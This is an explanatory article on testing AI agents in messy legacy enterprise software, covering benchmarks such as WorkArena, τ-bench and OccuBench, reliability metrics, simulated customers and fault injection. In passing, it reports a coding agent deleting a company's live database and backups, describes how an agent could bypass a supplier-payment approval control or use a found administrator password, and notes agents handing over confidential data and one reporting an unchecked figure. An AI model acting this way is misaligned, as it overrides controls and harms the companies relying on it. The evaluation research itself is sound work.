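# Testing AI agents in messy legacy enterprise software

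## What makes enterprise software hard for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or operating a screen. For example, a program that opens the accounting system, finds an invoice and pays it is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to pay the invoice is not. Much of the office work that companies would like to hand to agents happens in enterprise systems, the software that manages an organisation's core records and processes for finance, stock, customers and staff. SAP, Oracle, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow sell some of the best-known systems, and each customer sets up its copy differently.

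Many of these systems are old. A legacy system is one still in use even though its technology, documentation or interface is hard to change or replace. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines it as "outdated or obsolete" in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO reviewed 69 federal systems and identified the eleven most in need of modernisation. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. The two Treasury systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

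Researchers mostly test agents in sandboxes, which contain software, data and accounts isolated from live systems and are usually reset to the same state before each run. Sandboxes tend to be tidy, with consistent records, complete instructions and working tools. It is unclear how well an agent's score in a sandbox predicts its performance on a forty-year-old payroll system.

### How an agent benchmark works

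A model on its own only produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A capable model can therefore score poorly because its harness is clumsy.

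A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score them. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) divides each task into four parts: an instruction, a starting state for the software, a reference solution that proves the task can be done, and a validator. The validator is a program that checks the system's state after a run, independently of what the agent reports.

In a test of a flight-booking agent, a script first fills a database with invented passengers and flights. The agent receives a request to move a passenger to Friday, along with a few functions for searching flights and changing reservations, and works until it decides it has finished. Anthropic uses a nearly identical example to explain why the agent's closing message does not count. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. After the run, the script restores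 the database to its starting state for the next one.

The reset makes runs comparable, but it can also let a script score well by repeating recorded actions. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs and replayed them with a small script that didn't read the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On a benchmark the team built with varying data, visual themes and opening screens, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

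Official guidance on testing AI agents is new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent tests because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration.

### Six kinds of friction

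Friction is any feature of an environment that makes a task harder without being part of the task's goal. Enterprise software has a lot of it. It helps to sort this friction into six kinds, though real cases mix them.

Undocumented business rules are probably the hardest difficulty for an outsider to see. A business rule is logic inside an enterprise system that automatically changes or blocks records when a condition is met. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ServiceNow, a platform for IT support and other internal services, where the form requires resolution notes once a support worker sets an incident to "Resolved". That requirement appears on the screen, but other rules produce hidden state, meaning facts that affect the outcome and that the agent never sees. In *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, assigning an asset lowers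 the recipient's security clearance, but the agent sees only a success message.

Agents also have to deal with dirty or conflicting data. For example, a database may list the same customer twice, with different spellings and addresses, and nothing to mark which entry is current.

Some enterprise software has no API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program sends commands to another. If a warehouse tracks its stock in a 1990s desktop program without an API, an agent has to use the program as a person would, reading screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. This is expensive even with modern software. When Rana and Ivanov gave agents identical tasks in Odoo, an open-source business suite, the agents that worked through the user interface cost several times more than those that worked through code.

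Companies also deliberately split access rights across roles. Dynamicspedia's *A purchasing agent is not allowed to maintain vendor bank details* (2020), a post about Microsoft's business software, describes the usual aim, which is that no single person should be able to create a supplier, enter its invoices and prepare the payments. An agent that works under one employee's account has the same access limits as that employee.

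Unreliable services also make enterprise software hard for agents, because an agent can't always tell whether its action succeeded. If the connection times out after it submits a payment, trying again will pay the supplier twice if the first payment went through. D'Oro and colleagues list other ways live services can vary during testing: interface updates, changed data, network interruptions, and A/B tests that show users different versions of a page. They want to keep all of this out of the sandbox because nobody can reproduce a result that depends on it.

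The last difficulty is that agents can take actions they cannot undo. The founder of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, says that a coding agent used a single command to delete the company's live database and the volume-level backups that would ordinarily be used to restore it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours.

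### One supplier and one invoice

Suppose an agent is told to correct the bank account of the supplier Norvik Tools and then release invoice 4417, which is on hold. A hold stops the company from paying an invoice.

In a clean sandbox, the job takes four calls. The agent searches for Norvik Tools and finds one record, writes the new account number, releases the hold, and reads the invoice back to check the result. The validator confirms that the new number is there and the hold is gone, then records a pass.

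In a more ordinary company, the same task could involve the complications below. Most come from the documentation of real products, though a given company may not have them all.

The search returns two records for Norvik Tools, because somebody created a second one when the supplier changed its legal name. The newer record has the recent purchase orders, but the invoice belongs to the older one. An agent that picks the newer record will correct the wrong account, and every call will return success.

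Accountants also guard bank details more closely than any other field. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a supplier or a manager and asks for money to be sent to a new account. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion. Accounting software can therefore require a second person to approve a change to these details. How the software handles an agent's change depends on the product and on a setting.

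Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* describes three settings for changes that arrive by data import. The software can overwrite the account number without approval, reject the import, or update the unprotected fields and store the new account number as a proposal that somebody must then submit for approval. Under the third setting, an agent can import a correction and see the unprotected fields change while the old account number stays in force. A clerk who makes the same change in the web client sees "(requires approval)" beside the field.

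In SAP, by contrast, the new number takes effect at once, but the software keeps the supplier out of the payment run until a second authorised person confirms the change. Nobody may confirm their own change. A clerk at the screen sees a pop-up explaining this, which SAPinsider reproduces. In the cloud version, the second person has to confirm suppliers one at a time because SAP leaves out mass confirmation for security reasons. SAP explains in a support note that the block covers the automatic payment run but not manual payments, so an agent with enough rights could pay the invoice by hand and bypass the control without noticing.

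The manufacturers document these mechanisms, but nobody wrote down which setting the company chose. The agent has to work that out from a status field or by asking a colleague.

In Oracle's software, a clerk can release some invoice holds by hand, but others disappear only after somebody fixes the cause and runs the validation again. For example, a clerk cannot manually release the hold placed when an invoice amount differs from the sum of its parts. Oracle's *Types of Holds* also lists an option that stops all payments to a supplier's site without placing a hold on the invoice, so an agent could clear every hold on an invoice and the supplier would still go unpaid.

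A clerk might be able to release an invoice held over a price difference, but if the agent's account lacks that permission, the agent needs help from other people. For example, according to UC Riverside's *Invoice Holds*, questions about price and quantity go to the buyer, while departments correct receipts, confirm deliveries with the supplier, and then notify accounts payable.

The best the agent can do is identify the record that the invoice uses, submit the new account number for approval, ask the right person to release the hold and report that the invoice is still unpaid. The validator from the clean version would fail an agent that did this but pass one that came across an administrator's password and used it.

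### The first enterprise benchmarks

Researchers began to build tests around this kind of work in 2024. *WorkArena*, by Drouin and colleagues, brought commercial enterprise software into agent testing with 33 tasks that run on real ServiceNow instances, which the company offers free to developers. The tasks cover basic operations such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. Even after basic cleaning, the code of one page runs to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For many tasks, validators check the result by querying the platform's own database. Within months a follow-up, *WorkArena++* (2024), called the original tasks "extremely simplistic and trivial for humans" and added 682 harder ones.

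*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a customer, played by a second language model, and a written policy. The agent has to get the facts from this customer, who is a shopper or an airline passenger, follow the policy and leave the database in exactly the right state. The paper also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. An agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed in three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks at a single attempt, and its pass^8 on retail was about 25%.

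*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), released at the end of that year, simulates a software start-up with its own code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat system. A language model plays the agent's coworkers, and the agent can get some of the information it needs only by messaging the right one. The 175 tasks have checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit. The best model in the revised version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Building tasks this realistic is labor-intensive. Rana and Ivanov report that it took roughly 3,000 person-hours, or about 17 hours per task.

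*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on sales as well as service tasks in Salesforce, the customer-management platform. It uses tens of thousands of linked records generated for two fictional companies, one that sells to businesses and one that sells to consumers. About two thirds of the professionals asked to judge the data found it realistic. Leading agents succeeded in around 58% of cases when they received the whole request at once, and in 35% when they had to get the details by questioning a simulated user. Without special prompting, agents hardly ever refused to hand over confidential data. However, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the tasks only involve reading data, so an agent cannot damage a record.

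These scores come from models that are now several generations old, and the benchmarks have successors. τ²-bench added 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has 173 tools in ten domains, compared with 28 in two in the original. On one τ²-bench booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the validator marked it as a failure. Models have more room to improve on the newer enterprise tests. On ERP-Bench, Rana and Ivanov's set of 300 Odoo tasks, models from 2026 followed every rule and instruction in 25.9% of trials and reached the best possible decision in 17.4%.

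The early designs still matter because they were deliberately tidy. Each WorkArena instruction contains all the information the task requires. Yao and colleagues chose the "simplest possible" database structures and rewrote the customer's instructions until only one final state could be correct. Xu and colleagues aimed for tasks clear enough that a human worker would need no further instructions from the person who set them. Huang and colleagues checked their records for duplicates and formatting errors, so the agent would never have seen the second Norvik Tools. An automatic validator needs a definite right answer, and most of the problems in the supplier example make the right answer harder to define.

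Interpreting such tests requires knowing which way their results err and what the tests are for. A tidy test may overstate what agents can do because it leaves out problems such as duplicate records and missing permissions. It may also understate what they can do, because it leaves out the colleagues, logs and manuals that would help, or because it marks a good solution wrong. A finance director deciding whether an agent can run accounts payable unattended needs to know how often it fails in routine work, whereas a safety tester needs to know whether a model could do something seriously harmful even once, given a good harness and plenty of attempts.

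## Why a tidy test can overstate or understate ability

A benchmark score is the share of tasks an agent completed in the test's own environment, usually with one attempt at each. The finance director instead needs to know the agent's reliability in deployment, meaning how dependably it handles the company's own tasks in the company's own systems. The safety tester also needs a different measure, the agent's best performance under strong elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, for example by improving the harness or raising the budget.

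### Three numbers behind one score

Suppose two agents each score 50% on a set of invoice tasks. Agent A has an even chance of completing each task, while Agent B always completes the same half and always fails the rest.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which researchers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$, the pass^k measure from τ-bench. Suppose Agent A has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while Agent B always completes half the tasks and always fails the rest. Over five attempts per task, Agent A completes about 97% of the tasks at least once but only 3% of them every time. For Agent B, both figures are 50%. A safety tester should worry more about Agent A, while a finance director could use Agent B if somebody can find out which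 half of the tasks it completes.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, which gives 0 for Agent A and 1 for Agent B. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five runs at each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, which has general assistant tasks involving web pages and files, and part of τ-bench. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Accuracy rose quickly over those 24 months, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

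Repeated runs in one sandbox still measure only part of an agent's reliability in deployment, because the company's tasks and systems also differ from those in the sandbox. Pass@k is a particularly poor guide to that reliability. D'Oro and colleagues note that it comes from code generation, where a tester can discard the failed programs and keep the one that works. In business software, an attempt changes the records. An agent that pays the wrong supplier on its first attempt and the right one on its second succeeds under pass@2, even though the company has paid twice.

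Even the average success rate is less certain than it looks, because tasks in one application share menus and forms. An agent that misreads one form may fail a whole group of tasks. D'Oro and colleagues found that error bars that treat tasks as independent can miss the true success rate more than half the time.

### The case that tidy tests overstate

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. They argue that overstatement can occur because benchmarks need tasks that can be specified exactly and graded automatically, and developers can train models on just that kind of task. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, which is their second reason.

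A model may have practised on tasks much like those in a benchmark, even if its developer kept the test tasks themselves out of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. This needs a task, an environment that resets and an automatic check of the result, and a benchmark supplies all three. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations, is also a platform for training.

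A script that only repeats known answers can outscore the model that produced them. D'Oro and colleagues built one that replays recorded clicks without reading the screen. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it scored 41.5%, while the model that supplied the recordings scored 32.7%. The researchers also proved that if such a script stores one successful run per task out of k attempts, its expected score on a fixed, deterministic benchmark equals the model's pass@k. With enough attempts, the script's score approaches 100% on any such benchmark where the model has some chance of succeeding at each task.

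That result shows that a fixed benchmark cannot separate memory from skill, but it doesn't show that commercial models have memorised anything. The model's score on the team's varied benchmark must come largely from skill, since the script nearly always failed there. Leaks do happen, though. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) evaluated a sample agent from τ-bench's official code and only afterwards discovered that the worked examples in its prompt included real benchmark tasks.

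Training on a type of task can also produce real ability at it, so an agent that has practised on thousands of ServiceNow forms is probably better at filling them in. Its score overstates its ability only to the extent that the skill fails to carry over to a customer's own version, with extra fields and rules that weren't in the training.

Designers removed duplicates and ambiguities from the early enterprise benchmarks on purpose. Removing a problem inflates a score only if the problem would have caused failures, and agents can often work around trouble. The logs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, include agents that recovered from failed tool calls. To measure the size of the effect, researchers have to add faults to clean environments. A tidy sandbox may also lower scores, because it leaves out sources of help as well as trouble.

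### The case that they understate

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate ability, because their budgets are too small to bring out a model's best work and because nobody helps the agent past incidental obstacles, which graders then count as failures.

Their main evidence on budgets is the cost of ambitious trials. Their own trial, in which an agent published an app in Apple's App Store, cost about $1,000, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude agents write a C compiler. At $1,000 a task, running the 300 tasks in Rana and Ivanov's ERP-Bench once would cost $300,000, so designers of large benchmarks have to settle for cheaper runs.

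It is unclear how much ability a limited test budget hides. In the long trials that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and did not rise consistently with difficulty. In the App Store trial, building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent checking for Apple's decision. A bigger budget helps an agent that can use it to search longer or check its work, but not one whose account lacks permission to release an invoice.

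The standard example of an incidental obstacle is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. *BrowserArena* (2025), a test of agents on live websites, lists CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners among the prominent causes of agent failure. If an agent is asked to compare the prices of two printers but can't get past a CAPTCHA on the shop's front page, the test doesn't show whether it could have compared them.

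However, passing a CAPTCHA also takes ability. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten families of interactive CAPTCHAs, on pages with nothing else in the way. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but still made mistakes when it had to select icons in order or rearrange a board, and most agents were far from dependable. These puzzles require an agent to recognise what is on the screen and act on it precisely, as it must in an old warehouse program without an API.

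*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives a rough idea of how common such obstacles are. On three benchmarks, covering web research, scientific code and reproducing published results, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. For an agent that fails half its tasks, that would be 20% of all tasks, so removing every obstacle could raise its score from 50% to 70% at most. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of those tasks may have failed for other reasons. On two of the benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks.

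Whether an obstacle is incidental also depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know if a model can write an app may reasonably set aside a login problem. But if the plan is to hand over accounts payable, getting a new bank account approved is part of the job, so the test has to count it.

Human help also makes an agent's ability harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues stepped in five times during the App Store trial. Four of those interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness, which a fully automatic benchmark might have counted against the agent. They acknowledge that help makes it harder to separate the agent's work from the people's. They also warn that one success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and recommend also reporting success per dollar spent, or pass@k for a large k.

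The same test score can overstate how reliably an agent will work in deployment and understate the best it can do. It overstates reliability when the agent has trained on similar tasks or the test leaves out the mess of real systems. It understates the agent's best performance when the test gives it a small budget and no help. A score of 50% can therefore be too high for a finance director who wants to know how reliable the agent will be, and too low for a safety tester who wants to know the most it can do. Lack of help can also make the score too low as a forecast of deployment, since a new clerk routinely gets help from colleagues, and an agent that could ask them too might do better at work than in the test.

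### How small failures multiply

To see how large these errors could get, suppose a task takes thirty steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%.

If the messy sandbox adds five friction points, such as a duplicate record or a connection that times out, and the agent gets past each one 80% of the time, its chance of getting past all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Its chance of finishing the whole task then falls to about 24%. The same agent that looks fairly good in the clean sandbox would fail about three times out of four in the messy one.

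Both calculations multiply probabilities as if the events were independent, meaning that success at one point doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In real work it often does, and the table shows how that changes the result.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| Thirty steps at 99% each, no friction | 74% |
| Five independent friction points at 80% each, no retries | 24% |
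| The same five points, with one retry at each that has a fresh 80% chance | 60% |
| The same five points, where a retry meets the same obstacle | 24% |
| One shared cause that decides all five points together, at 80% | 59% |

Retries help most when the failure is temporary. If a service fails at random 20% of the time, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. If the agent's account lacks a required permission, the second attempt will fail too.

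Five friction points often have a single cause. An agent that has worked out how a company marks its outdated supplier records may get past all five, while one that hasn't will fail at the first. The chance of finishing is then 59%, even though each friction point on its own still stops the agent one time in five. Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of finishing. An unnoticed early mistake, such as editing the wrong Norvik Tools record, can make every later step less likely to succeed, so the 99% measured on isolated steps would be too optimistic.

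The same arithmetic shows how a test can understate ability. Suppose an agent would complete 90% of tasks if nothing got in its way, but an incidental blocker ends 40% of runs. If blockers are independent of the agent's other failures, it will score 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Independence matters less here, because the score would be 60% if blockers hit every run that would have failed anyway, and 50% if they hit only runs that would have succeeded. Whether the agent can get past a blocker matters much more. If it gets past half of them, its score rises to 72%.

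All these percentages, including the 40%, are invented to illustrate which facts a tester needs to collect: how many friction points a task has, whether those points share a cause, and whether trying again helps. The 40% is unrelated to the share of failed tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

### Faults in the test beds

The argument so far assumes that the test bed works as its designers intended. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption for 34 tools meant to change data, across four benchmarks. They treated each tool's description as a contract. For three benchmarks, they wrote the contract in a form that a program can check, ran the tool in a fresh copy of the environment, and compared the records before and after. For the fourth, MedAgentBench, they read the code instead.

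MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record, where a task may be to enter a measurement or order a treatment. When an agent submits the measurement or order, the software returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark changes the record. The designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but not anywhere the agent would read it. The grader then uses the success message as its evidence that the write took place.

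Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks involve a write, and the grader never reads the new record back. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to about 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether an agent composed the right request. A real hospital system could still reject that request or save only part of it. An agent also gains nothing by reopening the record to check its work, because the record will be unchanged.

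The auditors found another kind of fault in τ²-bench's telecoms tasks. According to one tool's description, a phone line must be active before a customer can buy extra data for it. The check that should enforce this is switched off, so the tool adds the data to a suspended line and bills the customer. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which this happens, and the benchmark gave all of them full marks. When they repaired the tool, all 1,120 failed. However, none of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, and nobody knows how often a real agent would.

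Bellibatlu and colleagues found that in AgentDojo, a benchmark about agent security, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data behave differently from their descriptions. For example, according to one description, a cancelled event disappears from the calendar, but the event still turns up in searches. An agent that notices this and tries again could lose marks because of the test bed's error. The true number of faulty tools may be higher, because the checking program missed most of the faults that the researchers planted to test it. They showed that such faults exist in the other benchmarks they audited, but not how common they are. They don't claim that any published score is wrong.

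Faulty tasks can make agents look better or worse than they are, even within one benchmark. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Doing nothing can pass a task when the right outcome is an unchanged database, which inflates the score of an agent that gives up. Yet other researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

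Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, argues that such flaws compound the way an agent's mistakes do. In his model, the validity of a score is at most the product of the fractions of valid signal kept by the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the signal, 42% remains. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and he warns that models from one provider may share biases, which would make even 42% too high.

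He presents the formula as a heuristic, and it is best treated as one. He could not quantify the grading stage for any of the benchmarks he examined. The formula also counts every error as a loss, but errors in a success rate can cancel out. A test with lenient grading and an unusually difficult simulated customer might produce a roughly accurate rate by accident.

### Simulated customers and real ones

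Researchers have compared simulated users with reality more directly than any other part of the test bed. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench tasks with one agent, GPT-4o, and varied who played the customer.

The same agent attempted all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with each of four models simulating the customer. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other two models produced rates in between. A gap of nearly 9 points could reverse the ranking of two agents if their developers tested them with different simulators.

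The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero out of five to five out of five. This gave them 18 tasks with a simulated average of 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which seems close to the simulated average.

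The average hides errors in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On the moderately difficult tasks, its success rate fell from 60% in simulation to 39.0% with Americans. Weighted across all difficulty levels, the typical gap was 15 points.

Part of the result on the hardest tasks may be chance. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will fail all of five attempts about a third of the time. If researchers pick tasks that scored zero, some of those scores will be bad luck and would rise on a second run even with the same simulator. Chance explains less of the drop from 60% to 39%, because 39% is below the overall average for people. But each level has only three tasks, so one odd task could change the figure a good deal.

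Simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each type and blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated ones but only 24% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the customer was usually responsible, having misunderstood the instructions or carried out only part of them. A company that relied on the simulation might focus on correcting the agent's tool calls when it needed an agent that notices when a customer is confused.

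The gap also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated customers were also a worse stand-in for AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people work through all 165 retail and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Real customers give information a little at a time and get annoyed, whereas simulated ones tend to supply their name, email address and order number at once. The agent succeeded less often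 with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

Participants also reported whether the agent had done what they wanted. They called the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic grader had failed, and judged 33% of the conversations it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. The grader's verdict therefore barely predicted the customer's. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. But a validator that checks only the database can still pass an agent that left the customer dissatisfied, or fail one that solved the problem in an unexpected way.

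Both studies tested customer service with role-playing participants. The simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany may differ from real ones in other ways. For example, a real buyer may take two days to reply to a question about an invoice and answer only half of it, while a simulated buyer answers at once and in full. Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers use simulators for broad comparisons, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

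## Experiments that add faults to clean environments

Researchers can use fault injection to find out how much a clean test environment inflates scores. They add errors or damaged data to the environment and measure how far the success rate falls. Software engineers tested ordinary programs this way long before language models existed.

### How the experiment works

An agent attempts the same tasks with and without a fault. The model, harness, instructions and validator stay the same, so apart from chance, any difference in success comes from the fault. In the Norvik Tools example, a researcher could run the four-call task 100 times unchanged, then make the supplier search time out once in each of another 100 runs. If the agent succeeds 90 times without the timeout and 72 times with it, the timeout lowers the success rate by 18 percentage points.

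Comparing an agent's behaviour with and without a fault only works if nothing else changes. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that changes one tool response and holds the others constant, so that a developer can trace a change in the agent's behaviour to that response.

The fault also has to reach the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) automatically checks that the clean condition never produces a fault and that each type of fault fires exactly once. Two of its four faults affect a specific tool, which the researchers picked from the reference solution because a fault in an unused tool has no effect. These two faults still fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. If the success rate fell by 10 points across all trials but the fault fired in only 71% of them, the drop in the trials where it fired would be about 10/0.71, or 14 points.

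### Visible errors and silent damage

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 tasks from 100 kinds of work, such as auditing expenses, dispatching trains and triaging emergency patients. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the software used in each task. It receives a description of the system and its starting state, then makes up a response to each of the agent's tool calls. The average task takes about 16 calls, and an automatic verifier checks each run against a rubric.

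Fifteen models completed between 53% and 80% of the tasks under clean conditions, and GPT-5.2 completed the most. The researchers then retested nine of the models with three kinds of faults added.

| Condition | What the tools return | Average success, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal responses | 67.5% |
| Visible errors | Timeouts, refused connections, server errors | 62.6% |
| Silent damage | Missing fields, shortened lists or old values, with no error message | 53.4% |
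| Mixed | About half of each | 54.4% |

All the faults were temporary. By default, each run had two, and each fault affected two consecutive tool calls. An agent could therefore recover from any fault by repeating the request, twice if necessary.

A visible error shows which call failed, so the obvious response is to retry it. Silent damage looks like a normal answer, as when an old COBOL program drops the leading digits of a number that is too long for its field, so the agent will retry only if it suspects the data. All nine models did worse with silent damage than with visible errors. *AgentCheck* also identifies silent data faults, rather than crashes, as the main weakness of five agent configurations.

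Hu and colleagues also conclude that silent damage is harder than a mixture of faults, but this is much less certain. Five of the nine models did worse with the mixture. The averages differ by one point, and leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 would reverse their order.

The faults affected some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 3 points with visible errors and 18 with silent damage, while Kimi K2.5 lost 14 and 24. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained a point with visible errors, but that is only about four tasks and probably chance. In one task about bus schedules, Kimi got one server error and stopped after one of the four required actions. Opus got four errors on the same task, retried after each one and finished.

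A property valuation shows how silent damage can lead to a wrong decision. The agent had to work out whether a building with 15 flats earned enough to satisfy its lender, but the tool returned records for only two flats. Both Opus and Kimi noticed the gap and asked again. Opus got the full list and correctly concluded that the building fell short, because its income was 1.19 times its debt payments and the lender required 1.20. Kimi got the same two records, assumed that the other 13 flats were like them, and reported a ratio of 1.72. It could have asked a third time or reported that the data was incomplete.

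Performance fell as the number of faults rose, which supports the view that the faults caused the drop. Opus completed 71.5% of the tasks with one mixed fault per run, the same as under clean conditions, and 60.2% with four.

### When a language model plays the software

Although GPT-5.2 was the best agent in OccuBench, it was the worst at simulating the environment. Hu and colleagues tested eight agents with each of three models as the simulator. The agents averaged 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2.

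The researchers traced several of these failures to the simulator, GPT-5.2, whose errors could make an agent fail despite sensible work. In a hospital task, it invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them, but the rubric required the room that another patient had just left. In another task, it left the only suitable specialist off the staff list. It also rejected a customer's return as too late, although the task set no deadline for returns.

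The comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash somewhat, because the team had used that model to check that every task was solvable. Qwen 3.5 Plus had no such advantage, but it produced similar scores and ranked 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order as Gemini did. A simulated environment can therefore rank agents fairly consistently if the simulator is good.

Simulation also makes the fault results less certain. The researchers add faults by writing extra instructions into the simulator's prompt, so the simulator has to generate the damage, stop after the right number of calls and keep everything else consistent. If it makes mistakes, they cause some of the 14-point drop attributed to silent damage. A conventional program that intercepts tool calls gives tighter control over the faults.

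### How the choice of faults changes the result

Rabanser and colleagues used such a program in their reliability study. It gives each tool call a 20% chance of a fault and draws the type of each fault from a fixed distribution.

| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Internal server error | 25% |
| Rate limit (the service refuses because it has had too many requests) | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
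| Partial or shortened response | 5% |
| Malformed response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

They measure the result with a robustness ratio, which is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

An agent that completes 60% of tasks in the clean condition and 54% with faults has a ratio of 0.9. A weak agent can score well because the ratio measures how much of its clean performance an agent keeps. OccuBench uses a similar ratio based on each model's worst fault condition. MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for first place at 0.87, though in their worst conditions MiniMax completed 47% of the tasks and Gemini 63%.

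Most models scored close to 1.0 on τ-bench and nearly as well on GAIA. The agents rarely met a fault, so these scores do not contradict OccuBench. According to the published pseudocode, the program retries a selected call up to three times before it shows the agent anything, and these retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a call is selected (0.2) and all three retries fail (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) is about 2%. An agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a one in three chance of meeting a fault. Nine in ten faults are visible errors, so about one call in 500 returns a partial, malformed or empty response.

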